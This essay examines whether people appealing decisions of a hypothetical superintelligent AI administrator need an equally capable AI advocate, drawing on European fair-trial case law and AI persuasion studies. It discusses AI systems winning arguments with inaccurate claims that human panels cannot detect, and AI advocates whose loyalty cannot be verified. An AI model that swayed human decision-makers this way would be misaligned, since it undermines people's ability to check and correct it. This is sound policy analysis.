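# Equality of arms and AI advocates for people contesting superintelligent decisions

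## Challenging a decision made by a system that argues better than people do

Equality of arms is the fair-trial requirement that each party to a dispute have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage compared with its opponent. Courts developed it for disputes among people and human-run institutions, where the disadvantage might be a missing lawyer, a withheld document or too little time. A superintelligent AI system would reason and argue much better than the best humans in practically every field, so a person contesting one of its mistaken decisions could have a lawyer, the documents and plenty of time and still have little chance of showing the mistake.

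No such system exists, but several companies aim to build something like it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, noted in the brief for its contest *Superintelligence Imagined* that Meta and OpenAI, among others, had reaffirmed their commitment to building AI more capable than humans across a range of domains. Companies and public bodies already use far simpler algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or hours of home care. People's experience of contesting those decisions is the closest thing to a record of what challenging a machine involves.

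### The parties to an appeal

An appeal of this sort has three roles: the decision-maker, the challenger who contests the decision, and the tribunal that hears both and can overturn it.

British welfare appeals offer a working model. The *Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Social Entitlement Chamber) Rules 2008* cover disputes over social security, child support, asylum support and compensation for criminal injuries. When someone appeals, the decision-maker becomes a "respondent", a party to the case like the challenger. Under Rule 24, the decision-maker has 28 days to respond in most cases. It must state whether it opposes the appeal and on what grounds, and it must provide its written reasons and, unless the tribunal directs otherwise, every relevant document it holds. The challenger then has a month to reply with her own arguments and documents.

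On appeal, the body that weighed the case as an official argues one side of it. A government department brings a case file and some experienced staff to this role, but a superintelligent decision-maker would bring its whole ability to argue. This would be a problem in the appeals it opposed, though the rules allow a decision-maker to leave an appeal unopposed, and a well-designed system might concede often.

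### Contesting a decision and receiving an explanation of it

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If the legal ground for such a decision is a contract or the person's consent, she keeps at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, as one probably would for a public hospital system, Article 22 leaves suitable safeguards to that statute.

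An explanation of a decision is different from a chance to challenge it, though courts connect the two. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of its ruling in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the firm behind the assessment had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that let the customer understand and challenge the result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not.

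The ruling treats an explanation as preparation for a challenge, but there are good reasons to doubt that it prepares people well. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that an account of how a system reached a decision does not show whether it followed the applicable rules. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision but cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. The organisation also chooses what an explanation includes, whereas in a real contest the affected person directs the inquiry.

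*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) observes that research on explaining AI decisions has concentrated on recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a better result, such as paying off an outstanding loan. Recourse assumes the decision is correct, so it serves a different purpose from contesting, which starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong.

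### A refusal of treatment

Suppose a region has fewer places for a hospital treatment than patients who need it, and lets a superhuman AI administrator allocate them. The administrator estimates each patient's chance of benefiting and offers places to those above a threshold. It refuses one resident, explaining in writing that, given her history and test results, her chance of benefiting is too low. She appeals to a panel of three people, who can overturn the refusal and order the treatment. The administrator defends its decision before the panel.

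Medicine already uses algorithms to allocate treatment. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe a system that appears to discriminate by age, with some younger patients seemingly unable to receive a transplant however ill they are. But that algorithm only ranks patients, and people have to defend the ranking, whereas the administrator in the example does both jobs.

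The example is deliberately generous to the resident. Stewart lists five ways in which contesting a decision can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons without evidence, has evidence but no forum, finds a forum without standards, or wins and sees nothing corrected. The example assumes that none of these applies, that the panel is independent, and that the administrator does not lie, so only the difference in ability remains.

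Even so able a system can be wrong, and definitions from Freiesleben and colleagues help explain why. Let *y* be 1 if the resident would benefit and 0 if she would not. The "normatively correct" decision, judged by the decision-maker's own aims, matches *y*. Nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the "epistemically correct" decision is to treat her if *p(x)*, the probability that she would benefit given her recorded characteristics *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ*. In practice the system has only an estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and a version of her characteristics that may contain mistakes, *x̃*, so it treats her if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

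Errors can enter at each substitution. The estimate may be off, or the record may be wrong or omit a crucial fact. A superintelligence would presumably make better estimates, and it might notice an odd entry in a file, but it could not account for something that nobody had recorded and that it could not infer. Even perfect estimates would leave some mistakes. If the threshold for treatment is a 0.3 probability of benefit and the administrator correctly puts a group of patients at 0.2, it refuses all of them, although about one in five would have benefited.

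The resident might also challenge the standard itself, such as ranking patients by expected benefit rather than by how long they have waited or how sick they are. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside. Superior reasoning may not settle them.

### Where the resident falls behind

She first has to find the error. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse its decision by its own standards: other, equally well-supported models disagree about her case; some of the information about her is wrong; or the system neglected a fact that would overturn the result. She has a fair chance of spotting wrong information, since she may know her own life better than the administrator does. But she cannot build rival models, and she will struggle to guess which neglected fact would have changed the result.

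Even simple software can have faults that the people it affects cannot see. *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016) describes a woman who relied on aides to bathe, dress and feed her. The state had cut her hours under a new algorithmic system, along with those of 47% of the programme's participants. A problem in the state's software came out during the trial through Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who had invented the algorithms. The judge ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. Someone contesting a superhuman AI's decision may have no such expert to call, because perhaps no human understands the system that well.

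Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. One researcher coded all the cases. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection effects, because the cases that reach a court, and the challengers who get access once there, are not typical. The figures therefore do not show that access produces victories, but they do suggest that challengers without it have poor prospects.

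Collecting evidence also takes people. Legal Aid of Nebraska and three other organisations brought one man's suit over an algorithm that cut home-care services, according to the National Health Law Program's page on *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*. The resident in the example receives the file without a dispute, but she must still work out what else to ask for. Stewart proposes a right to run the system on altered inputs and see whether the result changes. That would be valuable to someone who knew which inputs to alter, but the resident would have to guess which tests would expose a weakness, something the administrator could work out.

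The resident then has to turn what she learns into an argument. If she finds out that a patient with nearly identical results got a place, she will want to argue that like cases deserve like treatment, and the panel may sympathise. Yet on the analysis of Freiesleben and colleagues, the comparison shows at most that the system made a mistake somewhere among cases close to hers, possibly by treating the other patient. The administrator would immediately point out that this does not show the refusal was wrong. Legal rules can also defeat a challenge. Six of Stewart's cases concerned online platforms, and in all six the challengers had full access to the algorithm but lost because Section 230, a US statute, shielded the platforms from liability.

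The gap between the two sides is probably widest when the resident has to answer the reply. Under rules like the British ones, she would have a month to do so, and her opponent could anticipate her points and answer each with figures. Some of its answers could be true but irrelevant. For example, someone defending the British liver algorithm can say that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after it was introduced. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm treated a particular young patient fairly. An experienced advocate would notice the change of subject. A resident facing dozens of such answers, all better expressed than her own case, might miss it, and if she doesn't object, the panel has little reason to look for the problem itself.

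We can only guess how badly she would do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites some early evidence that when AI agents of unequal capability negotiate with each other, the weaker one predictably loses. But a negotiation has no tribunal to protect the weaker side, and both parties in these negotiations were machines. Studies of how well AI systems persuade people are closer to her situation.

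### The proposal

The remedy examined here is to give the resident an AI advocate, a system that prepares and argues her case. It would have equal capability, meaning it could find, build and answer arguments as well as the administrator can. It would go through her records, decide which comparisons and tests to request, draft the appeal and deal with the reply. The panel would still be human, but it would hear superhuman arguments from both sides instead of only from the administrator.

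Others have proposed related ideas, though few go this far. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that most envisaged the familiar channels of complaints, ombudsmen and courts. Only a couple considered contesting a decision within the AI system itself or with the help of another one.

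*Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses universal basic agency, a proposal that would entitle everyone, as a matter of justice, to an AI agent of sufficient quality, even if other people had stronger ones. Sufficiency is a reasonable standard for booking travel or filling in forms, but in a contest, what counts as sufficient depends on the opponent. The reason to demand equality here is that an advocate good enough against a human official might be useless against a superintelligent administrator.

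Giving each challenger an advocate would not directly help people who never appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which for four years automatically issued welfare debts by matching benefit payments to tax returns. A tribunal overturned some of the debts, but the scheme kept running, and the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. Many of the people affected had never contested their notices.

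For the resident who does appeal, the proposal raises the questions of whether equal advocates would make the contest fair and whether she could trust hers. She needs an advocate because she cannot argue at the system's level, so she would struggle to tell whether it had made her best case or left something out. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), which argues that AI agents should serve users rather than platforms, concedes that ensuring an agent's loyalty to its user is "far from solved".

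The evidence on both questions is indirect, because nobody can observe the resident and the administrator arguing before a panel. Case law records what judges have required when one party badly outmatched another, but the parties were always humans or human institutions. Legal and economic theory addresses what an outsider can learn from opponents who each want to win, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about those opponents. Experiments with current AI systems are closest to the proposal, especially those in which two systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. However, these systems are not superintelligent, and researchers usually choose questions whose right answers they already know, while the resident's panel would not know the right answer.

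## What equality of arms requires in European fair-trial law

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe. Anyone who believes one of those states has violated their Convention rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. Article 6 of the Convention gives people the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not mention equality of arms, a principle the Court's judges derived from the word "fair", one case at a time. The Court's registry summarises this case law in its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), which does not bind the judges.

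### From a closed hearing to a missing witness

Austria held Fritz Neumeister in custody from July 1962 to September 1964 while a judge investigated a large and complicated set of transactions. The courts heard the public prosecutor in closed session, without Neumeister or his lawyer, when they considered whether to release him. He complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the European Court of Human Rights did. The Commission's decision in *N.M. v. Austria* (1964) records his objection that these hearings had not respected "equality of arms". The Commission later concluded that Article 6 did not cover hearings about release, because they settled neither a criminal charge nor a civil right. In *Case of Neumeister v. Austria* (1968), the Court found against Austria only under Article 5(3), which limits how long a state may hold someone before trial,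 so Neumeister's equality-of-arms argument did not succeed.

The European Court of Human Rights gave a full definition for civil disputes 25 years later, in *Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands*. Dombo, a Dutch company, claimed that its bank had orally agreed to extend its credit. Only the company's managing director and the manager of the bank's local branch had attended the meeting. Dutch law at the time did not let a party testify in its own case. The Dutch appeal court treated the director as if he were the company and refused to hear him, but it heard the branch manager and then found that Dombo had not proved the agreement. The European Court pointed out that the two men had negotiated on an equal footing, and could not see why only one of them should give evidence.

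The Court's definition requires that a person have a "reasonable opportunity" to present her case, including her evidence, and that she not be at a "substantial disadvantage" against her opponent. Only the second requirement depends on how she compares with her opponent. This difference hardly matters in most disputes, but it becomes important when the opponent is far more capable than any lawyer.

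*Dombo Beheer* was decided by five votes to four, and a serious argument against the ruling was that Dutch judges, who could weigh testimony as they saw fit, could have allowed for the branch manager's ties to the bank. That works when a judge knows which way the evidence is biased and roughly by how much. The panel in the hospital example could likewise remind itself that the administrator is defending its own decision. But if the panel discounted everything the administrator argued, it would discount the sound points along with the unsound ones, and it may be unable to tell them apart.

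The majority found a breach in the conditions under which Dombo had to argue its case, without claiming that the company would have won with its witness. Hearing two conflicting accounts might have left the Dutch court no closer to a decision. The effect on the outcome can still matter, however. The Court's guide cites *Ankerl v. Switzerland* (1996), in which one side's witness gave evidence under oath and the other's did not. The Court accepted this because the difference had not in practice influenced the outcome.

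### Adversarial proceedings, access to a court and impartiality

Equality of arms overlaps with the right to adversarial proceedings, under which each party can see and answer everything put before the tribunal, but either can be violated without the other. Dombo could read the branch manager's testimony and attacked it at length in writing, yet it was still at a disadvantage. Conversely, if a court receives observations that it shows to neither party, the guide treats this as unfair but not as an inequality of arms, because both parties are equally uninformed.

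The Court lets the parties alone decide whether a document calls for a response, and it requires that they have the chance to respond in an appropriate form and within an appropriate time. This would help the resident only if she could tell which of the administrator's documents mattered.

The right of access to a court concerns an earlier stage, whether a person can bring a dispute before a tribunal at all. Court fees, short time limits and legal immunities can all prevent this. States may restrict access if the restriction has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. Both rights are at issue when someone is allowed to appear in court but cannot realistically present a case.

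The requirement of an impartial tribunal concerns whoever decides the case. If one of the panel's three members worked for the hospital, the resident could object that the panel was not impartial, even if the parties were well matched.

Equality of arms, by contrast, compares the parties with each other, in this case the administrator and the resident. Its definition does not require the judge to be as able as the people who argue before her, and human judges regularly decide disputes about medicine or engineering after hearing experts who know far more than they do. So the administrator's superiority over the panel may be worrying, but it is not in itself an inequality of arms.

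A party's influence over the court can still contribute to a breach. According to the guide's summary of *Yvon v. France* (2003), one side had much better access to relevant information, a dominant position in the proceedings and considerable influence over the court's assessment. This is probably the closest the case law comes to an opponent whom judges find very hard to resist. But that side had all three advantages, so the case does not settle whether influence alone would have been enough, and it offers even less guidance on influence that a party earned by arguing well.

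A government might try to avoid the comparison by calling the administrator a neutral adviser to the panel. Several governments have defended legal officials who address a court on similar grounds, arguing that they are neither parties nor allies of a party. The Court has instead examined the official's actual role, especially the content and effects of his submissions. A system that submits arguments for upholding its own refusal would be hard to present as neutral.

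### Two defendants against McDonald's

In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights had to consider how much legal skill one side may lack in a fair trial. McDonald's had sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel over a six-page leaflet, "What's wrong with McDonald's?", and claimed up to £100,000. Both were associated with the small London group behind the leaflet. Steel worked part-time in a bar for about £65 a week, when she had work. Morris was an unwaged single parent whose son was four when the trial started. Legal aid was not available for libel cases, so they defended themselves, and English law required them to prove that the leaflet's claims were true.

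The trial lasted from June 1994 to December 1996 and took 313 days in court, the longest in English history. It involved about 40,000 pages of documents and 130 witnesses, including experts on nutrition and degenerative disease. McDonald's had senior and junior libel barristers throughout, supported by solicitors and assistants. It spent more than £10 million on the case, according to an estimate in the British government's submissions. Steel and Morris raised about £40,000 in donations.

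The gap affected the defendants' access to transcripts. Each day's transcript cost about £750. McDonald's paid for it and at first gave the defendants free copies, but stopped when they refused to promise to use them only for the trial. The defendants then bought cheaper copies, which arrived about three weeks late. They had too few helpers to take full notes in court, and they told the Strasbourg judges that this had badly hampered their questioning of witnesses.

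The European Court of Human Rights said that whether a fair hearing requires legal aid depends on the facts of each case, particularly how much is at stake for the person, how complex the law and procedure are, and how effectively she can represent herself. States do not have to use public money to secure "total equality of arms". They may make legal aid depend on a person's means or prospects of success, and they may choose another method, such as simplifying the procedure, as long as nobody ends up at a substantial disadvantage.

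The Court compared the stakes with those in *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), where it had found that a woman seeking a judicial separation needed legal assistance. More is at stake in family relationships than in most libel claims, but Steel and Morris had not chosen to go to court, and they were defending their freedom of expression. They also ended up owing £36,000 and £40,000, large sums relative to their incomes, although McDonald's had not tried to collect.

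To assess complexity, the Court compared the case with *McVicar v. the United Kingdom* (2002), another English libel case in which the defendant had no legal aid. McVicar had one main allegation to prove, in a trial of just over two weeks, and the Court did not think the law or procedure was complex enough to require legal aid. Steel and Morris had to deal with many allegations on scientific and commercial subjects. Legal argument alone took about 100 days, and the British courts considered some of the issues too complicated for a jury.

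McVicar was also better placed to defend himself. He was an experienced, well-educated journalist, and a specialist solicitor represented him before the trial and on appeal. He lost some of his evidence because he did not follow the rules of court, but he still failed to establish a breach of Article 6. The principle evidently does not protect people from every mistake that a lawyer would have avoided. Steel and Morris were articulate and resourceful too, and they proved several of the leaflet's claims. But they represented themselves for most of a much larger case, including every hearing about whether the leaflet was true.

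### Why a helpful judge was not enough

The British government argued that the courts had made up for the imbalance. The trial judge reworded the defendants' questions to witnesses and relaxed the usual formalities. The Court of Appeal did legal research to supplement their submissions and let them raise a defence they had not used at the trial. Volunteer lawyers drafted the defendants' first pleadings and represented them at five pre-trial hearings and on three occasions during the trial.

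The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged all of this but held that, in a case so complex, it could not replace "competent and sustained representation by an experienced lawyer". The proceedings were so long partly because the defendants were inexperienced. A lawyer might also have won some of the preliminary disputes, such as the one over a sworn statement that Morris had made in unrelated proceedings about his home. McDonald's used the statement against him, and he and Steel maintained that a mistake in it was the main basis for finding that he had helped publish the leaflet. The Court found a violation of Article 6.

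Its reasoning fits what one would expect of a judge in that position. She can reword a clumsy question, but she cannot easily supply one that nobody thought to ask, because she hasn't spent months preparing one side's case. If she had, the other side could reasonably complain that she was no longer neutral.

Steel and Morris had complained to Strasbourg once before, but the Commission rejected their application in 1993, remarking that they seemed to be making a tenacious defence without legal aid. The trial had not yet begun, and the Court later explained that nobody could then have foreseen its scale. People who appear to be coping may still be at a serious disadvantage. If the resident wrote an excellent letter of appeal, perhaps with help from an ordinary chatbot, a panel might conclude that she needs no further assistance.

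The state was responsible for the unfairness even though a private company had brought the case. The Court ordered the United Kingdom to pay the two defendants €35,000 in damages and €47,311 in costs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The principle could therefore matter when a company's AI system makes the contested decision, provided the challenge goes to a national court and Article 6 covers the dispute.

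### Equal to the task or to the opponent

*Steel and Morris* leaves it unclear what was unequal. One reading is that two untrained people faced a task that called for a lawyer. The Court's test supports this reading, since none of its three factors mentions the opponent. The Court took as its benchmark an experienced lawyer who knew the case, and did not suggest that she had to be as good as the company's leading barrister. *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)284* (2011) also supports this reading. In it, the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments, described the inequality as a denial of legal aid.

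On another reading, the gap between the two sides made the trial unfair. The European Court of Human Rights wrote that the disparity in legal assistance was so great that, in such a demanding case, it was bound to cause unfairness. The definition the Court applied, from *Dombo Beheer*, also concerns disadvantage in relation to an opponent.

In 2005 the same remedy would have satisfied both readings, so nobody had to choose between them. An experienced libel lawyer could have handled the case and competed with the more expensive lawyers on the other side. Against a superhuman opponent, the two readings require different things. If the state gave the resident a good human lawyer, it would satisfy the first reading, but under the second she might still be at a substantial disadvantage, possibly not a much smaller one than if she had no lawyer.

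The second reading fits the words of the definition better, but it fits less well with how the Court has used the principle. The guide lists eleven examples of breaches, and in most of them a court, an official or a rule gave one party something that the other lacked. For instance, one party did not receive the other's appeal, or a judge refused to postpone a hearing when a party was in hospital. Only *Steel and Morris* is mainly about the skill available to one side. None involves two properly represented parties, one of whom simply argued better.

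Courts routinely tolerate differences in talent between opposing lawyers, and the rule that total equality is unnecessary allows them to. This is presumably acceptable because a competent lawyer usually understands a brilliant one's argument and can give the judge some kind of answer. If that stopped being true, the reason for tolerating the difference would be much weaker, though we can only guess whether the Court would then change its approach.

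### The resident's appeal

These guarantees help the resident only if Article 6 applies to her appeal. It covers criminal charges and disputes over "civil rights and obligations". The Court decides for itself what counts as civil, and a dispute with a public authority under administrative law can qualify. The dispute must be genuine and serious, it must concern a right that national law at least arguably recognises, and its result must be directly decisive for that right. The panel can order the treatment, so her appeal easily meets the last condition. It is less clear whether she has such a right. She probably does if the law entitles patients to treatment when they meet certain criteria, but if it lets the region allocate places as it thinks best, the government will argue that she doesn't.

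The English Court of Appeal recently considered a similar argument. Ms Oji had asked for public funding for legal help with an application to the Windrush Compensation Scheme, which the state set up for people whom Britain had wrongly treated as having no right to live there. The court suggested that such claims could be civil rights, according to the New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026). But it found that Article 6 did not apply without a dispute, according to Casemine's *Windrush Compensation Scheme Claims Are Capable of “Civil Rights” Under Article 6*. On that reasoning, the resident could demand help with contesting a refusal but not with her original request for treatment.

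Her position would be stronger if she were fighting a criminal charge, because the Convention deals expressly with legal assistance for defendants. States have more freedom in civil cases, where she would have to rely on the test from *Steel and Morris*.

Her case is strong on the stakes, since her health and possibly her life depend on the result. It is less clear on complexity. Her file may be thirty pages long and the appeal form easy to fill in, but the case is hard because perhaps no human can follow the reasoning behind the administrator's estimate of her chance of benefiting. In *Steel and Morris* the signs of complexity were days in court, pages of evidence and expert witnesses, and her appeal might look simple on those measures. A sensible court would look beyond them, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it took account of the issues that British judges had thought too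 difficult for a jury.

As for her capacity to represent herself, she could be as articulate as Steel and Morris and still be unable to test the estimate, so there is a good argument that the state owes her some effective help. The state can choose how to provide it, and an AI advocate could be one way. But the guide cites *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005) for the point that people cannot properly state their case through representatives who depend on the other party. The state therefore could not meet its obligation by letting the administrator, or a system the administrator controls, speak for her.

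The administrator's reasons might also be inadequate. In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), an authority explained its decision too briefly and generally for the person to mount a reasoned challenge, and the courts then declined to let her submit arguments in support of her case. Both problems contributed to the breach. The resident can submit whatever she likes, but a letter stating only that her chance of benefiting was too low would raise the problem of inadequate reasons.

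The state would probably reply that tribunals can manage without lawyers when the panel takes an active part. *Steel and Morris* does not rule this out, because it concerned an exceptionally demanding trial. But the judges who helped those defendants were experienced lawyers who could follow what the company's barristers were doing. The resident's panel might not see the weaknesses in the arguments it was trying to protect her from.

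Another defence is that the administrator is protecting the other patients in the queue. The Court accepts that public prosecutors may have some privileges in litigation against a private individual because they protect the legal order, as long as those privileges do not put her at an undue disadvantage. It also judges proceedings as a whole, so a good safeguard at one point can make up for a restriction at another. A state could use both ideas to defend a somewhat uneven contest, but it would find it harder to defend one that the resident had almost no chance of winning even when she was right.

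The case law does not settle whether a competent human lawyer would be enough, and the Court may not have faced anything similar yet. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* lists cases selected for updating the guide. None of the short descriptions in its fifty most recent entries, which run from July 2024 to October 2026, mentions a decision that an AI system made or defended. The closest case to the resident's problem may be *Veldsink-Schoonbeek and Veldsink v. the Netherlands*, about people who won administrative cases but could recover only a flat rate towards their legal costs.

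The Court also has not said how large a difference in ability must be to count as substantial. It has never needed to, because even the best human advocates are not that far ahead of competent ones. The definition also leaves open how a state should close the gap. The state could strengthen the challenger or restrict what the decision-maker may do.

If the resident had an advocate as capable as the administrator, the parties would be equal in ability on either reading of *Steel and Morris*, even if the three panel members could not follow either side's arguments. But according to the guide, the Court cannot use Article 6 to decide whether the result of a civil case was itself fair. If the panel heard two superhuman arguments on equal terms and chose the wrong one, the resident would have no complaint about equality of arms.

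## The argument for giving challengers an equally capable AI advocate

In *Steel and Morris*, the European Court of Human Rights treated an experienced lawyer as the remedy for an uneven trial. The argument for an AI advocate concerns hearings in which that lawyer would be outmatched too. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A hearing is unfair if one party is at a substantial disadvantage against its opponent.
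2. A party who reasons and argues far less well than her opponent is at a substantial disadvantage.
3. No human lawyer can close the gap between a challenger and a superintelligent decision-maker.
4. An AI advocate of equal capability can close it.
5. Therefore, the state owes the challenger such an advocate.

The premises support a right to a hearing without a substantial disadvantage. This is slightly weaker than a right to an equally capable AI advocate, because states may choose how to prevent the disadvantage. Providing such an advocate is the most direct way to do so.

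### Courts have never equalised talent

The first premise is close to the Court's own definition, so the dispute is over how much it covers. Since courts tolerate differences in talent between lawyers, an opponent of AI advocates can argue the resident's position is only an extreme case of something the law has always accepted.

Some philosophers think the law should not accept unequal legal resources. *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon, 2020) observes that defenders of adversarial trials usually claim that competition between the parties brings out the truth. That claim is hard to reconcile with letting one side buy much better lawyers. In *The Equalization of Legal Resources* (1988), Alan Wertheimer argued for levelling down what parties can spend on civil cases. According to *Leveling Down Legal Resources* (2024), his reason was that the side that deserved to win would then win more often.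 Frederick Wilmot-Smith's *Equal Justice* (2019) argues from fairness. According to the Oxford Law Faculty's *'Equal Justice' by Frederick Wilmot-Smith* (2019), he holds that people should share the benefits and burdens of a legal system equally. He would abolish the private market in lawyers.

Wilmot-Smith's test of a fair contest is less strict than his remedy. Gilles and Friedman's *Examining the Case for Socialized Law* quotes him as saying that adjudication may be fair so long as your lawyer is "not much better or more resourced than mine". That is a reasonable answer to the objection about talent, since a court can tolerate ordinary differences between lawyers without tolerating an enormous one.

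Gilles and Friedman doubt that equality matters in itself. They point out that poor people in court mostly face the state, insurers and debt collectors, which use ordinary lawyers. These opponents win because they appear in court repeatedly and the poor person usually has no lawyer. If so, giving everyone a competent lawyer would achieve most of what Wilmot-Smith wants. This is a strong objection, but it depends on the opponents having ordinary lawyers, and the administrator would bring the same extraordinary ability to every appeal, however small.

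Gilles and Friedman also dislike helping the poor by limiting the rich, and giving challengers an AI advocate would not limit the rich. Wilmot-Smith wants to ban private hiring of lawyers partly because rich clients take the few best ones. Software can run in many copies, so giving one patient an excellent advocate need not leave another without one, though each copy would need computing power.

However, greater equality does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. *Leveling Down Legal Resources* describes a hypothetical in which rich and poor parties each deserve to win half of their cases against each other. With equal lawyers, each side wins half, and the court decides 80% of cases correctly. The rich then get better lawyers and win 60%. Accuracy falls to 70% if the extra victories come from cases that the poor deserved to win, but rises to 90% if they come from cases that the rich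 deserved to win and would otherwise have lost. The article calls it more plausible that good lawyers mostly prevent mistakes against their own clients, but presents this as an intuition.

Similarly, the administrator's skill might mainly stop the panel from overturning correct refusals. The unfairness to the resident must therefore come from what happens when the refusal is wrong.

### A benevolent administrator

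Equality of arms compares the positions of opposing parties, and a benevolent administrator may not seem like an opponent. Its goal is to treat the patients who would benefit. If the resident is one of them, she shares that goal and hardly needs protection from a system that is trying to help her.

But the system has already concluded that she isn't among them. A well-meaning system with a mistaken estimate would defend it sincerely and with all its ability, and could be just as hard to answer as one trying to save money. Its goodwill also extends to everyone in the queue, so it can't speak for her alone, just as a doctor who cares about all her patients can't speak for only one of them when choosing between them.

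Benevolence would still help in some ways. The administrator might concede quickly when someone pointed out a mistake, and it might avoid arguments that worked on the panel's emotions. It could even offer to argue the resident's case. But if it could see its mistake, it would already have changed the decision, so the case it presented would probably lack the argument she needed.

### Being out-argued

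The second premise requires that superior ability can win for the side that is wrong, since losing to a correct argument is not a disadvantage in the relevant sense. This is fairly easy to accept for reasoning ability, because the panel may never consider a flaw that the resident cannot find. How much a gap in persuasive ability would add is an empirical question, which large experiments have now studied.

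*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, and compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

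The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their conversations raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. Then 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

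Professional experience did not help much either. The AI systems beat 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for talking to an AI system.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants mostly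 could not tell them apart.

This counts against the intuition that skilled advocates mostly prevent mistakes, since being persuasive in these conversations had little to do with being right. But a hearing differs in ways that should help the resident. Each participant heard only one side and wasn't asked to reach a correct decision, whereas the panel would read a file and hear the other side's reply. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), so an experienced panel might be harder to sway. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people may do better face to face, for example in a courtroom.

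The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading would not help the resident much if the panel decided her case within days.

The experiments also can't measure how well a superintelligence would argue. A tribunal could impose a page limit to control the volume of argument, which might be enough against present systems. But a superhuman administrator would presumably still fill its one page with the sentences most likely to convince that tribunal's members. The second premise is plausible on this evidence, but the size of the disadvantage is still a guess.

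### What a human lawyer can do

Lawyers can make a large difference in an unequal contest between humans. In *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001) studied tenants whom landlords had taken to New York City's Housing Court for unpaid rent. By one 1993 estimate, 98% of landlords there had lawyers, compared with 12% of tenants. Between September 1993 and June 1994, a legal aid programme interviewed poor tenants waiting in line at the Manhattan courthouse. A sealed envelope determined whether each tenant was offered a volunteer lawyer. The study compared 134 tenants who were offered one with 134 who were not.

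The court gave judgment against 32% of the tenants assigned to get a lawyer and 52% of the others. This gap understates the effect of having a lawyer, because only 56% of the first group received one, while 4% of the second group found their own. After adjusting for this, Seron and colleagues estimated the figures at 22% with a lawyer and 51% without. The difference was large even though the cases went to three judges known for being fair and willing to help people without lawyers.

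Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, got a very different result. They followed 207 people who had asked the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau for help, some of whom were randomly selected for an offer of representation. The bureau, run by law students, represented people in Massachusetts whom the state had refused unemployment benefits or whose benefits were under challenge. A judge heard each case afresh in a short trial. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, and it delayed their cases by about two weeks.

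Greiner and Pattanayak caution that they could have missed a small benefit, and that they could not draw a firm conclusion about people who used a lawyer, as opposed to those who were offered one. They suggest that the bureau may have attracted unusually capable clients, that the judges may have been good at helping people without lawyers, or that the issues may have been simple.

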